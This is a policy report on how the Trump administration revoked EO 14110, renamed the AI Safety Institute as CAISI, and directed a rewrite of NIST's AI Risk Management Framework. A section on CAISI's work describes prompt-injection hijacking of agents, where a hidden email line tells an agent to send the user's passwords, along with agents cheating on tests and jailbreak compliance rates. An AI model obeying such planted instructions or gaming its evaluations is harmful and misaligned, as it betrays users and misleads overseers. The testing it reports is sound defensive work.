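# The Trump administration's changes to US AI safety policy and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

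## Federal AI safety policy before January 2025

US federal policy on the risks of artificial intelligence has come mostly from presidents and their agencies, with Congress playing a small part. Under President Joe Biden, its three main pieces were an executive order issued in October 2023, a government institute that tested advanced AI models, and a voluntary guide to help organizations manage AI risks. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. By the end of July 2025, his administration had renamed the institute and called for a rewrite of the guide.

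How much the Trump administration's changes mattered depends partly on whether the measures it changed were binding, meaning that a law or an official with legal authority required companies or agencies to follow them. Voluntary measures work only to the extent that people adopt them. Most of Biden's AI policy was voluntary for companies, and the main exception was a reporting requirement.

### Executive Order 14110

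On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), a written directive to federal agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), addresses two concerns. The first is that very capable models could help people make biological weapons or attack computer networks, or could escape human control. The second is that AI systems already used in hiring, housing and health care deepen discrimination. The order instructs agencies to address both, but only the first concern led to a new duty for the companies that build AI.

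That duty applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that works across many tasks and performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human oversight through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if it had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests.

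Nobody can read such abilities off the plans for a model that does not exist yet, so the order also had a test that a company could apply in advance: computing power. Until the Commerce Department chose other conditions, the duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report as well, once a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. The two figures fit together. At full theoretical speed such a cluster needs 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a model. (Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so a real training run would take longer.)

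A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe what it had done to reduce the dangers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes measurement methods and mostly voluntary standards, was to produce guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report results on four subjects only if it had tested for them: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2, which set these requirements, gave Commerce no power to stop a release, however bad the results.

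Biden's legal authority to require reports from private companies came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to keep American industry ready to supply the national defense. It lets the president demand reports and records "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of the reporting, explained in a Federal Register notice (2024) that makers of military equipment and security software already used AI, and that dual-use foundation models could improve their products. BIS reasoned that the government therefore had to know which models existed, how reliable they were, how well their owners protected them, and what an adversary could do with them. This brought safety testing under a law about defense supply. It also kept the results from the public,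 because the act treats such submissions as confidential.

Commerce used the power before issuing a regulation. On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share their safety test results.

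On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule to make the survey a regular requirement. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months, or if it was acquiring a cluster above the threshold. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm that it had stopped for seven quarters in a row. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year. It also acknowledged that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule would have applied mostly to future models.

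Comments on the proposed rule were due by October 11, 2024, and the process went no further. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the rule as neither enacted nor finalized. When Trump revoked the order, the reporting requirement had been in use for about a year but had no regulation of its own.

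The order placed far more requirements on federal agencies than on companies. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, put the number for agencies at over 100. The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, to issue guidance directing each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety. These included checking data quality, looking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, and letting them appeal adverse decisions to a human. OMB issued a memorandum on using AI in March 2024 and another on buying it in September. These duties were binding, but the order excluded independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission from its definition of "agency" and only encouraged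 them to act.

### Why the next president could undo it

An executive order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. The next president holds the same powers and can generally revoke the order, but repealing a statute takes another act of Congress. The research service made the same contrast at the start of Trump's first term. In a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*, it said that a president can revoke a predecessor's orders at once, but that the Constitution does not let him "single-handedly repeal or amend statutes".

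Some executive orders change whenever the presidency changes parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

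The AI reporting requirement relied on both the Defense Production Act and EO 14110. Revoking the order left the act unchanged but removed the instruction to use its information-gathering powers on AI developers. A later president could give that instruction again. A finished BIS rule would have taken longer to remove, because an agency normally has to give public notice and take comments before it repeals a rule.

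### The AI Safety Institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 1, 2023, two days after EO 14110, at an international AI safety summit in Britain. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) assigned it to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, provide places to test them, and work with similar institutes abroad, beginning with the British one. Its first director was Elizabeth Kelly. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the institute was created within NIST at Biden's direction to support the Commerce Department's work under the order. Because the institute was created by presidential direction, the executive branch could change its name and tasks.

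AISI got access to unreleased models through memoranda it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these agreements, AISI would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work with the company on ways to evaluate capabilities and reduce risks (American National Standards Institute, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024). The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

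At the end of 2024, the government could require developers to report the results of their own safety tests, but it needed a developer's consent to run tests itself. Revoking the order ended the reporting requirement. The testing agreements did not depend on that requirement and could in principle continue for as long as both sides wanted.

NIST (2023) began recruiting members for an AISI consortium the day after the institute was announced. The consortium opened in February 2024 with more than 200 members by NIST's count, including AI companies, universities, government researchers and civil society organizations. It was meant to develop ways of evaluating AI systems and had no authority over AI developers.

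### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is older than the order and the institute, and it has a firmer legal basis because Congress called for it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The act became law on January 1, 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term. According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, it directs the agency, among other things, to develop a framework for reducing AI risks and to support standards for testing AI training data for bias. In developing the framework, NIST also drew on the principles in an order on trustworthy AI that Trump signed in December 2020. It published version 1.0 in January 2023, after three workshops and two public drafts.

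The act requires NIST to develop a framework and keep it up to date, but it imposes no duty on the framework's users. The framework's summary describes it as "intended to be voluntary" (NIST, 2023). GAO still listed NIST's duty among current federal requirements in September 2025, eight months after EO 14110 was revoked. The act does not, however, prescribe all of the framework's wording.

The full text, also from NIST (2023), lists the traits of a trustworthy AI system:

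- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing so
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully
- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system and its outputs
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
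- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

The traits of trustworthy AI in NIST's framework can conflict. Protecting privacy may reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and an organization may have to choose between a model that predicts well and one that people can interpret. NIST leaves these choices, and the exact threshold for each trait, to human judgment.

The core of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework consists of four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank, for example, could apply them to a model it wants to use to decide on loan applications.

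For the govern function, the bank identifies the laws that apply, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. The bank also makes its executives responsible for decisions about the model's risks. For the map function, staff write down the model's purpose and who will be applying, then estimate how likely and how serious each effect is. For example, the model might reject a creditworthy borrower, who may then lose a house, or approve a bad loan, which costs the bank money.

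To measure the risks, the bank tests whether the model predicts repayment for people unlike those in its training data and whether error rates differ between groups. It also checks whether it can explain a refusal and whether the applicant can appeal. Suppose the tests show that, among people who would have repaid, the model rejects 12 percent of women and 6 percent of men. To manage that gap, the bank can retrain the model, send doubtful cases to a loan officer, drop the project, or accept the gap and record it as a remaining risk. If it goes ahead, someone needs the means and the authority to switch the model off.

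NIST warns that these actions are not a checklist, and users may pick the ones that suit them. So the bank could work through all four functions and still launch the model with the gap in place, unless the lending law prevented it.

The AI RMF covers all kinds of AI. EO 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to it for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) in July 2024, applying the framework to the particular risks of these systems. Like the framework, the profile is voluntary, but NIST wrote it under the executive order rather than at the direction of Congress.

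### How a voluntary text gains force

EO 14110 set out ways for parts of the voluntary AI RMF to become binding. It gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the framework, as appropriate, into safety guidelines for owners of critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, officials had to take steps toward making all or part of them mandatory. The order also based its minimum practices for federal agencies partly on the AI RMF. These practices could reach private sellers too, because OMB had to find a way to align AI contracts with its guidance. A company that had never chosen to follow the framework might then find parts of it in a federal contract.

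Auditors put mild pressure on organizations to follow the AI RMF. An auditor judging how well a bank manages its AI risks needs a standard, and a public one from a federal agency is an obvious choice. The bank may depart from it but then has to explain why. Several state laws also refer to the AI RMF.

In all these cases, the law, the contract or the auditor imposes the duty, and NIST supplies its content. NIST can therefore change what others have to do by editing the framework, even though it has no power to enforce those duties. The effect of an edit depends on whether the law or contract refers to version 1.0 or to the current version.

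## January to June 2025: the order is revoked and the AI Safety Institute renamed

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked EO 14110 by signing EO 14148, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists EO 14110 59th. The order's opening section discusses diversity programs, border policy and climate, but does not mention AI.

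The revocation ended the instructions in EO 14110 but did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under them. Trump therefore told his directors of domestic policy and economic policy to review all those actions and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

EO 14179 gave the reasons specific to AI three days later. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Its opening states that it "revokes certain existing AI policies", but the rest of the text describes EO 14110 as already revoked and cancels nothing else by name.

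EO 14179 added a more detailed review. Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security had to examine every action agencies had taken under EO 14110 and identify those that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules permitted. The order also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI, and White House officials 180 days to write an action plan.

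EO 14179 justified these changes by the need to remove "barriers to American AI innovation", but did not name any. The reporting requirement for developers is the obvious candidate, but the Commerce Department's estimates suggest that its burden was small. A better argument for revoking the requirement is that Commerce could have changed the thresholds to cover many more companies without a vote in Congress.

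### What ended and what survived

The revocation on January 20 ended the duty to report large training runs, large computing clusters and safety test results to Commerce. The planned rule for quarterly reports had never taken effect, so there was no regulation to repeal. The revocation also canceled an instruction to officials to work toward mandatory AI guidelines for critical infrastructure. That instruction had not itself required anything of the companies that own power plants or pipelines.

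Most of the rest survived, at least for a time. The risk practices for federal agencies stayed in force until the budget office replaced its two memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. According to GAO, M-25-21, on the use of AI, replaced the March 2024 memorandum, and M-25-22, on buying AI, replaced the one from September 2024.

M-25-21 kept minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. For example, before an agency uses AI to help decide on disability benefits, it must test the system and assess its likely effects. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, ensure that a human can intervene, and give applicants a way to appeal. These practices bind agencies and affect private companies mainly when those companies sell to the government.

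Agencies still had AI rules to follow after the revocation. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach, from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. This figure is not directly comparable with the more than 100 requirements in EO 14110, because GAO counted only requirements with work still due.

Trump could not revoke NIST's statutory duties. Besides the 2020 act that called for the AI RMF, NIST cites the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which requires it to support technical standards for safe and trustworthy AI and set up facilities for testing AI systems. The AI RMF remained available and voluntary. AISI and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also remained in place because neither January order mentioned the institute.

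### Vance's speech and the threat to AISI's staff

In February, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the British summit where the Biden administration had announced AISI. He said the administration was interested in "AI opportunity" and not in "hand-wringing about safety" (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*). He welcomed international cooperation that "fosters the creation of AI technology" and objected to "onerous international rules". The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI.

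Britain did not sign either. Days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias. So the American renaming in June followed a similar step by a government with quite different politics.

AISI was losing its leaders at the same time. Laurie Locascio, the director of NIST, had left at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the director of AISI, announced her departure in early February. On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the dismissals might have ended AISI without any order to close it, because the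 institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation.

Three advocacy groups objected. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy told Meyer that the country would lose the "eyes and ears" it needed to see when AI might create nuclear or biological dangers, and that the savings would be trivial. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that closing AISI would not make American companies more competitive. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Lawfare's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* contrasted the plan with Trump's statement in EO 14179 about securing America's position as the global leader in AI.

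The point about eyes and ears was stronger than it would have been a month earlier because, with the reporting requirement gone, AISI's voluntary agreements were the main formal channel through which the civilian side of government learned about unreleased models. A former senior Commerce official similarly told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm in the short term, but that losing visibility into the most powerful models was more serious.

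NIST and the Commerce Department did not respond to Meyer's request for comment. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST at his confirmation hearing a few weeks earlier, calling it an "essential hub of knowledge". He said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI, built on standards like those NIST had produced for cybersecurity.

NIST also had support among Republicans in Congress. Before Trump took office, Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Bloomberg Government (*Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*) that the agency might be one of the more efficient ways to provide technical services across the government. When Axios asked about the cuts in February, his office declined to comment.

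### The March agreement for research partners

In March, AISI released a new version of its agreement for joint work with outside researchers. The Australian trade magazine B&T, summarizing a Wired report, wrote that the skills expected of partners no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". In earlier versions, AISI had encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, but it now asked them to "reduce ideological biases". It also removed the development of tools for identifying misinformation and deepfakes from the agreement, and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

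An unnamed researcher told Wired that ordinary users would suffer because AI would be "unfair, discriminatory, unsafe, and deployed irresponsibly". The administration had argued in EO 14179 that the government should not build social agendas into AI. The two sides meant different things by bias. A lending model that wrongly rejects more women than men is biased in the old agreement's sense, whatever its developer's politics. It is unclear whether researchers asked to reduce ideological bias should measure that gap.

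The new wording changed what partners would do with AISI, but they could still study discrimination on their own. NIST also still had a statutory duty to support standards for testing AI for bias. Work on deepfakes continued elsewhere in the agency. NIST (2026), a presentation from March of that year, shows its Information Technology Laboratory evaluating generated media, including deepfakes. The researcher's forecast about society as a whole therefore goes well beyond what a research agreement could cause. But the narrower complaint, that the government's main AI testing unit had stopped asking its partners to look for discrimination, is well founded.

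In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, and that NIST had faced tension between science and politics before.

### From AISI to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). This is an odd description of AISI, which tested models only with their developers' consent. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because CAISI was supposed to keep AI systems secure to national security standards while freeing innovators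 from the limits of those standards.

The change is easier to judge by comparing the two units' stated missions. AISI set out its mission in its May 2024 strategic vision, which NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* summarizes. Lutnick's statement lists six tasks for CAISI.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding idea | Beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science | Evaluate and enhance US innovation while keeping AI systems secure |
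| Testing of models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators |
| Risks | AI safety in general | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Standards | Develop and spread the practices of AI safety | Write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards |
| Main partners | Institutions and communities working on AI safety | Industry, as its "primary point of contact", and defense and intelligence agencies |
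| Other countries | Build a network of AI safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of US technology and ensure US dominance of standards |
| Rivals' AI | Not among its three goals | Assess rivals' capabilities, foreign influence and possible backdoors |

The table lists voluntary testing and voluntary standards for both AISI and CAISI. They differ most in foreign policy and in their attention to rivals' AI. AISI was to work with other governments on safety, while CAISI was to resist their regulations.

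The change in the list of risks is harder to interpret. The new list omits discrimination. It also omits the danger that a model might deceive people or evade their control, which EO 14110 had named and many safety researchers consider the most serious risk. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" favors those for which evidence already exists.

### CAISI's work up to March 2026

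Many people who followed AISI thought little had changed except the name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president had attacked the planned cuts in February, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The trade outlet MeriTalk also understood Lutnick to mean that the unit would not abandon safety concerns.

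CAISI's agreements with companies support this view. By March 2026, NIST listed memoranda with apparently three frontier labs, up from two in August 2024, as well as with the British institute and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The memoranda gave CAISI access to models before and after release. They also waived the companies' terms of service so that CAISI staff could try to break the models' safeguards, and provided for sharing the results confidentially. CAISI also worked with outside evaluators, including METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

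CAISI chaired a national security task force with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The group combines expertise that no single agency has. A biologist at one agency can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, while CAISI knows how to get that answer from the model. CAISI evaluated models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, much the same risks that had worried the Biden administration.

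In January 2025, while it was still AISI, the unit published experiments on hijacking AI agents. An agent is a model that acts on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email and opening files. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a line in an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. The unit built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so that it could test the attacks without harming anyone.

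Later, CAISI built a system that automatically searches for better attacks. It tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The amount of searching needed before an attack succeeds is a measure of how secure the model is. NIST's reason for this approach is that a fixed set of attacks often makes models look safer than they are, since real attackers adapt.

CAISI also studied how agents cheat on tests. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* mentions a December article on the subject, with lessons from the unit's own evaluations. This matters to people who worry about loss of control, since a model that games its tests may look more capable, or better behaved, than it is. CAISI asked the public how to secure agents and received about 400 replies. In the request, quoted by MeriTalk, it warned that agents might be open to "hijacking, backdoor attacks, and other exploits."

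The clearest departure from AISI is in the reports on Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on frontier US models to follow malicious instructions.
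- When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models.
- The best US model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did.

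The first two findings are ordinary safety research that AISI could have published. The performance comparison and the count of party narratives serve other purposes. Lutnick presented the whole report as proof that "American AI dominates" and credited the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had called for such evaluations. In November, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called it the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

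CAISI published detailed results about Chinese models, but its agreements with American labs kept the exchange of results confidential. Confidentiality makes sense when a report would show attackers how to break a model. It also means the public can check CAISI's claims about DeepSeek more easily than it can judge whether CAISI's testing has made American models safer.

### What critics made of the renaming

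Carvao (2025) argued in July that the new name marked a move from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability toward "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". CAISI's priorities in March 2026 fit that description fairly well. Three of the five focus areas NIST listed were the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and competition with China, and the other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. But "above all" is too strong, because CAISI was also testing whether models could help with biological and chemical weapons.

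*Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify claims about AI safety, groups the American renaming with the British one and with the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It argues that these changes had separate causes but together moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. This is right about how governments talked, but in practice CAISI still had access to some models before release, though only for as long as the companies agreed to give it.

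Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, objected instead that both governments had narrowed their attention to threats against the state and no longer counted harms to particular groups of people, such as discrimination. The case for the narrower focus is that other bodies can enforce discrimination law, while few can test whether a model can help with weapons. Oduro answers that discrimination is among the best documented harms of AI, and that turning research away from it leaves people exposed.

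She did not think AISI had handled the subject well either. At its first public workshop, in November 2023, she had asked for every working group to address bias and discrimination. That did not happen, and the Society and Technology group, the only one with "society" in its title, became Safety and Security. By her account, the institute had begun to set these concerns aside while Biden was still president.

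Oduro also doubted that the international network of AI safety institutes would survive CAISI's new stance toward foreign governments. The network survived but dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST later announced the network's list of key practices for evaluating AI.

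## July 2025: the instruction to rewrite the NIST framework

On July 23, 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had called for in EO 14179. One of its recommended actions directs NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan contains more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies, and by NIST's count more than 25 of them name NIST. Most of those give the agency new work, such as developing better tests of AI models.

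Read literally, the instruction requires only a small edit. The words "misinformation" and "climate" do not appear in the text of the AI RMF, and the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion" appears twice. Removing the framework's advice on discrimination or on AI's environmental impact would matter much more, but the instruction does not clearly cover that advice.

### The instruction and the order on "woke AI"

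The instruction comes under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values" (Goodwin, 2025). The White House wanted AI developers to respect free speech and the AI that the government buys to reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas" (IAPP, *White House unveils AI Action Plan*). Fortune (2025) traced this part of the plan to a complaint among Trump's supporters in the technology industry that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have a liberal bias.

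The White House did not explain how the AI RMF contributes to that bias, and the framework does not address the political views a chatbot should express. A better argument for the edit is that NIST should not use a federal guide to promote workforce diversity policies on which Americans disagree. Even a voluntary guide has influence, because auditors and some state laws refer to it.

Lawyers described the instruction's force differently. Goodwin wrote that the plan "orders" the Commerce Department to revise the framework. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) wrote in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan is not formally binding and does not require agencies to act. They are right about the law, since the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) presents its proposals as "Recommended Policy Actions". But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president,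 so it has good reason to treat a White House recommendation as an assignment. It has done so, although the plan set no deadline.

On the same day, Trump gave a related part of the policy legal force. In Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, he told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and, as *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership* puts it, "ideologically neutral". Being truthful includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. One of his examples of what he wanted to prevent was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures of them.

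Agencies have to write these conditions into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for removing its model. The order therefore directly affects companies that sell language models to the government, whereas the edit to the AI RMF directly affects no one until a company, an auditor or a law relies on the new text.

### What the AI RMF contains

The table shows how often the targeted terms appear in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and in the Generative AI Profile. The counts exclude figures and reference lists.

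| Term | AI RMF 1.0 | Generative AI Profile |
|---|---|---|
| "misinformation" | 0 | 6, including one "mis-information" |
| "disinformation" | 0 | 8 |
| "climate" | 0 | 0 |
| "diversity" | 7 | 3 |
| "diversity, equity, inclusion" as a phrase | 2 | 0 |

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out at the time, in *Trump's Plan for AI*, that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation.

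The NIST framework uses the phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in two places. A heading under the govern function advises organizations to give priority to workforce diversity when they manage AI risks, and an appendix includes experts in these areas among the people who might help design an AI system.

NIST makes two recommendations under the heading. The first is that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk, with diversity including discipline, experience and expertise as well as demographics. The second, that organizations should define who oversees an AI system, is unrelated to diversity. NIST could rename the heading, drop the word "demographics" and keep nearly everything else. It would also have to change an item under the map function that calls for demographic diversity among the people who study how a system will be used.

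NIST gives this advice because people with different backgrounds tend to question different assumptions, so together they find more problems. For example, a blind tester may discover that a bank's loan application does not work with a screen reader, which sighted colleagues might never check. After the edit, a company could still hire that tester, but it would have one less reminder to do so.

The NIST framework never mentions climate change by name, but it does cover environmental harm. Item 2.12 under the measure function recommends that organizations assess the "environmental impact and sustainability" of training and managing AI models. The framework also mentions the energy that large computations use and includes the planet among the things that AI can harm. A company could follow item 2.12 without considering climate change, for example by measuring how much water its data center takes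 from a local river. An official who removed only explicit references to climate change would leave the item in place, while one who took "climate change" to mean environmental concerns in general would delete it.

**Discrimination.** The most important uncertainty concerns bias. Fairness, "with harmful bias managed", is one of the framework's traits of trustworthy AI, and item 2.11 under the measure function recommends evaluating it. NIST describes three kinds of bias:

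- systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions and society
- computational and statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative samples
- human-cognitive bias, which affects how people interpret what a system tells them

All three can occur without intent to discriminate. NIST wrote in this passage that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity", but it did not use the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

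In the earlier example, a bank's model wrongly rejects 12 percent of creditworthy women and 6 percent of creditworthy men. If NIST deleted only the references to diversity, equity and inclusion, the framework would still advise the bank to look for such a gap. If NIST also deleted item 2.11 and the section on fairness, the bank could follow the whole framework without comparing the two groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act would still forbid the bank to discriminate, but the bank might not learn of the gap until a regulator or a rejected applicant discovered it.

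The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the framework to define aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias, so removing the subject of bias from the framework would be legally doubtful. The act separately requires NIST to support standards for testing training data for bias. NIST can drop the phrase "diversity, equity, and inclusion" without neglecting either duty. It can also delete misinformation, climate change and the makeup of a company's staff, because the act's provision on the framework does not require NIST to discuss them.

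### The Generative AI Profile

The White House did not mention the Generative AI Profile, though the same instruction would remove much more from it. Trump's January 2025 review already covered the profile because NIST wrote it under EO 14110. NIST's main *AI Risk Management Framework* page still listed the profile in June 2026.

The profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One of them, "information integrity", covers false and misleading content. NIST distinguishes misinformation, which people or models can spread unintentionally, from disinformation, which someone spreads to deceive. As an example of the harm, NIST cites a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that went viral and briefly caused a drop in the stock market.

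About 70 of the profile's suggested actions address information integrity. Many are methods for tracing where content came from and how it has changed, such as watermarking. These methods work the same way whatever NIST calls the risk, so the agency could replace the word "misinformation" with little effect on the guidance. Deleting the whole information integrity category would remove advice to companies on fact-checking their models' output and recognizing synthetic media.

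The administration wants some of this work. It recommended that NIST consider turning Guardians of Forensic Evidence, a program for evaluating deepfake detection, into a formal guideline. NIST planned to release the program's first tools and test data in September 2026 to help forensic examiners judge whether evidence is genuine. NIST also wrote in the profile that trustworthy information "acknowledges uncertainties", and Trump's order on "woke AI" made much the same quality a condition for selling language models to the government.

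The profile also covers environmental harm in more detail than the AI RMF does. NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco. It suggests that developers measure their energy and water use and check whether their carbon offsets work. These passages are about climate change, though NIST never uses the word "climate".

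NIST observes that image generators show too few women, members of racial minorities and people with disabilities when a user asks for pictures of chief executives or judges. It suggests several statistical tests for bias, including demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets a favorable decision. The bank's model passes this test if it approves the same percentage of women and men who apply.

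Another test, equalized odds, compares errors. The model passes if it rejects the same percentage of women and men among applicants who would have repaid, and approves the same percentage among those who would not have. The bank's model fails because the error rate is 12 percent for one group and 6 percent for the other.

An administration that objects to "social engineering" has more reason to dislike demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates even if one group is more likely to repay. Equalized odds takes repayment into account and requires only that the model's error rates be the same for both groups. NIST could therefore remove demographic parity and keep equalized odds, if it decided that the instruction applied to the profile at all.

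### The revision in 2026

NIST was slow to carry out the instruction. On March 27, 2026, eight months after the plan, the agency told an advisory committee that a revised AI RMF was among its future projects. On April 7 it released a concept note for another companion to the framework, on AI in critical infrastructure, and by June it had stated on its website that it was revising version 1.0.

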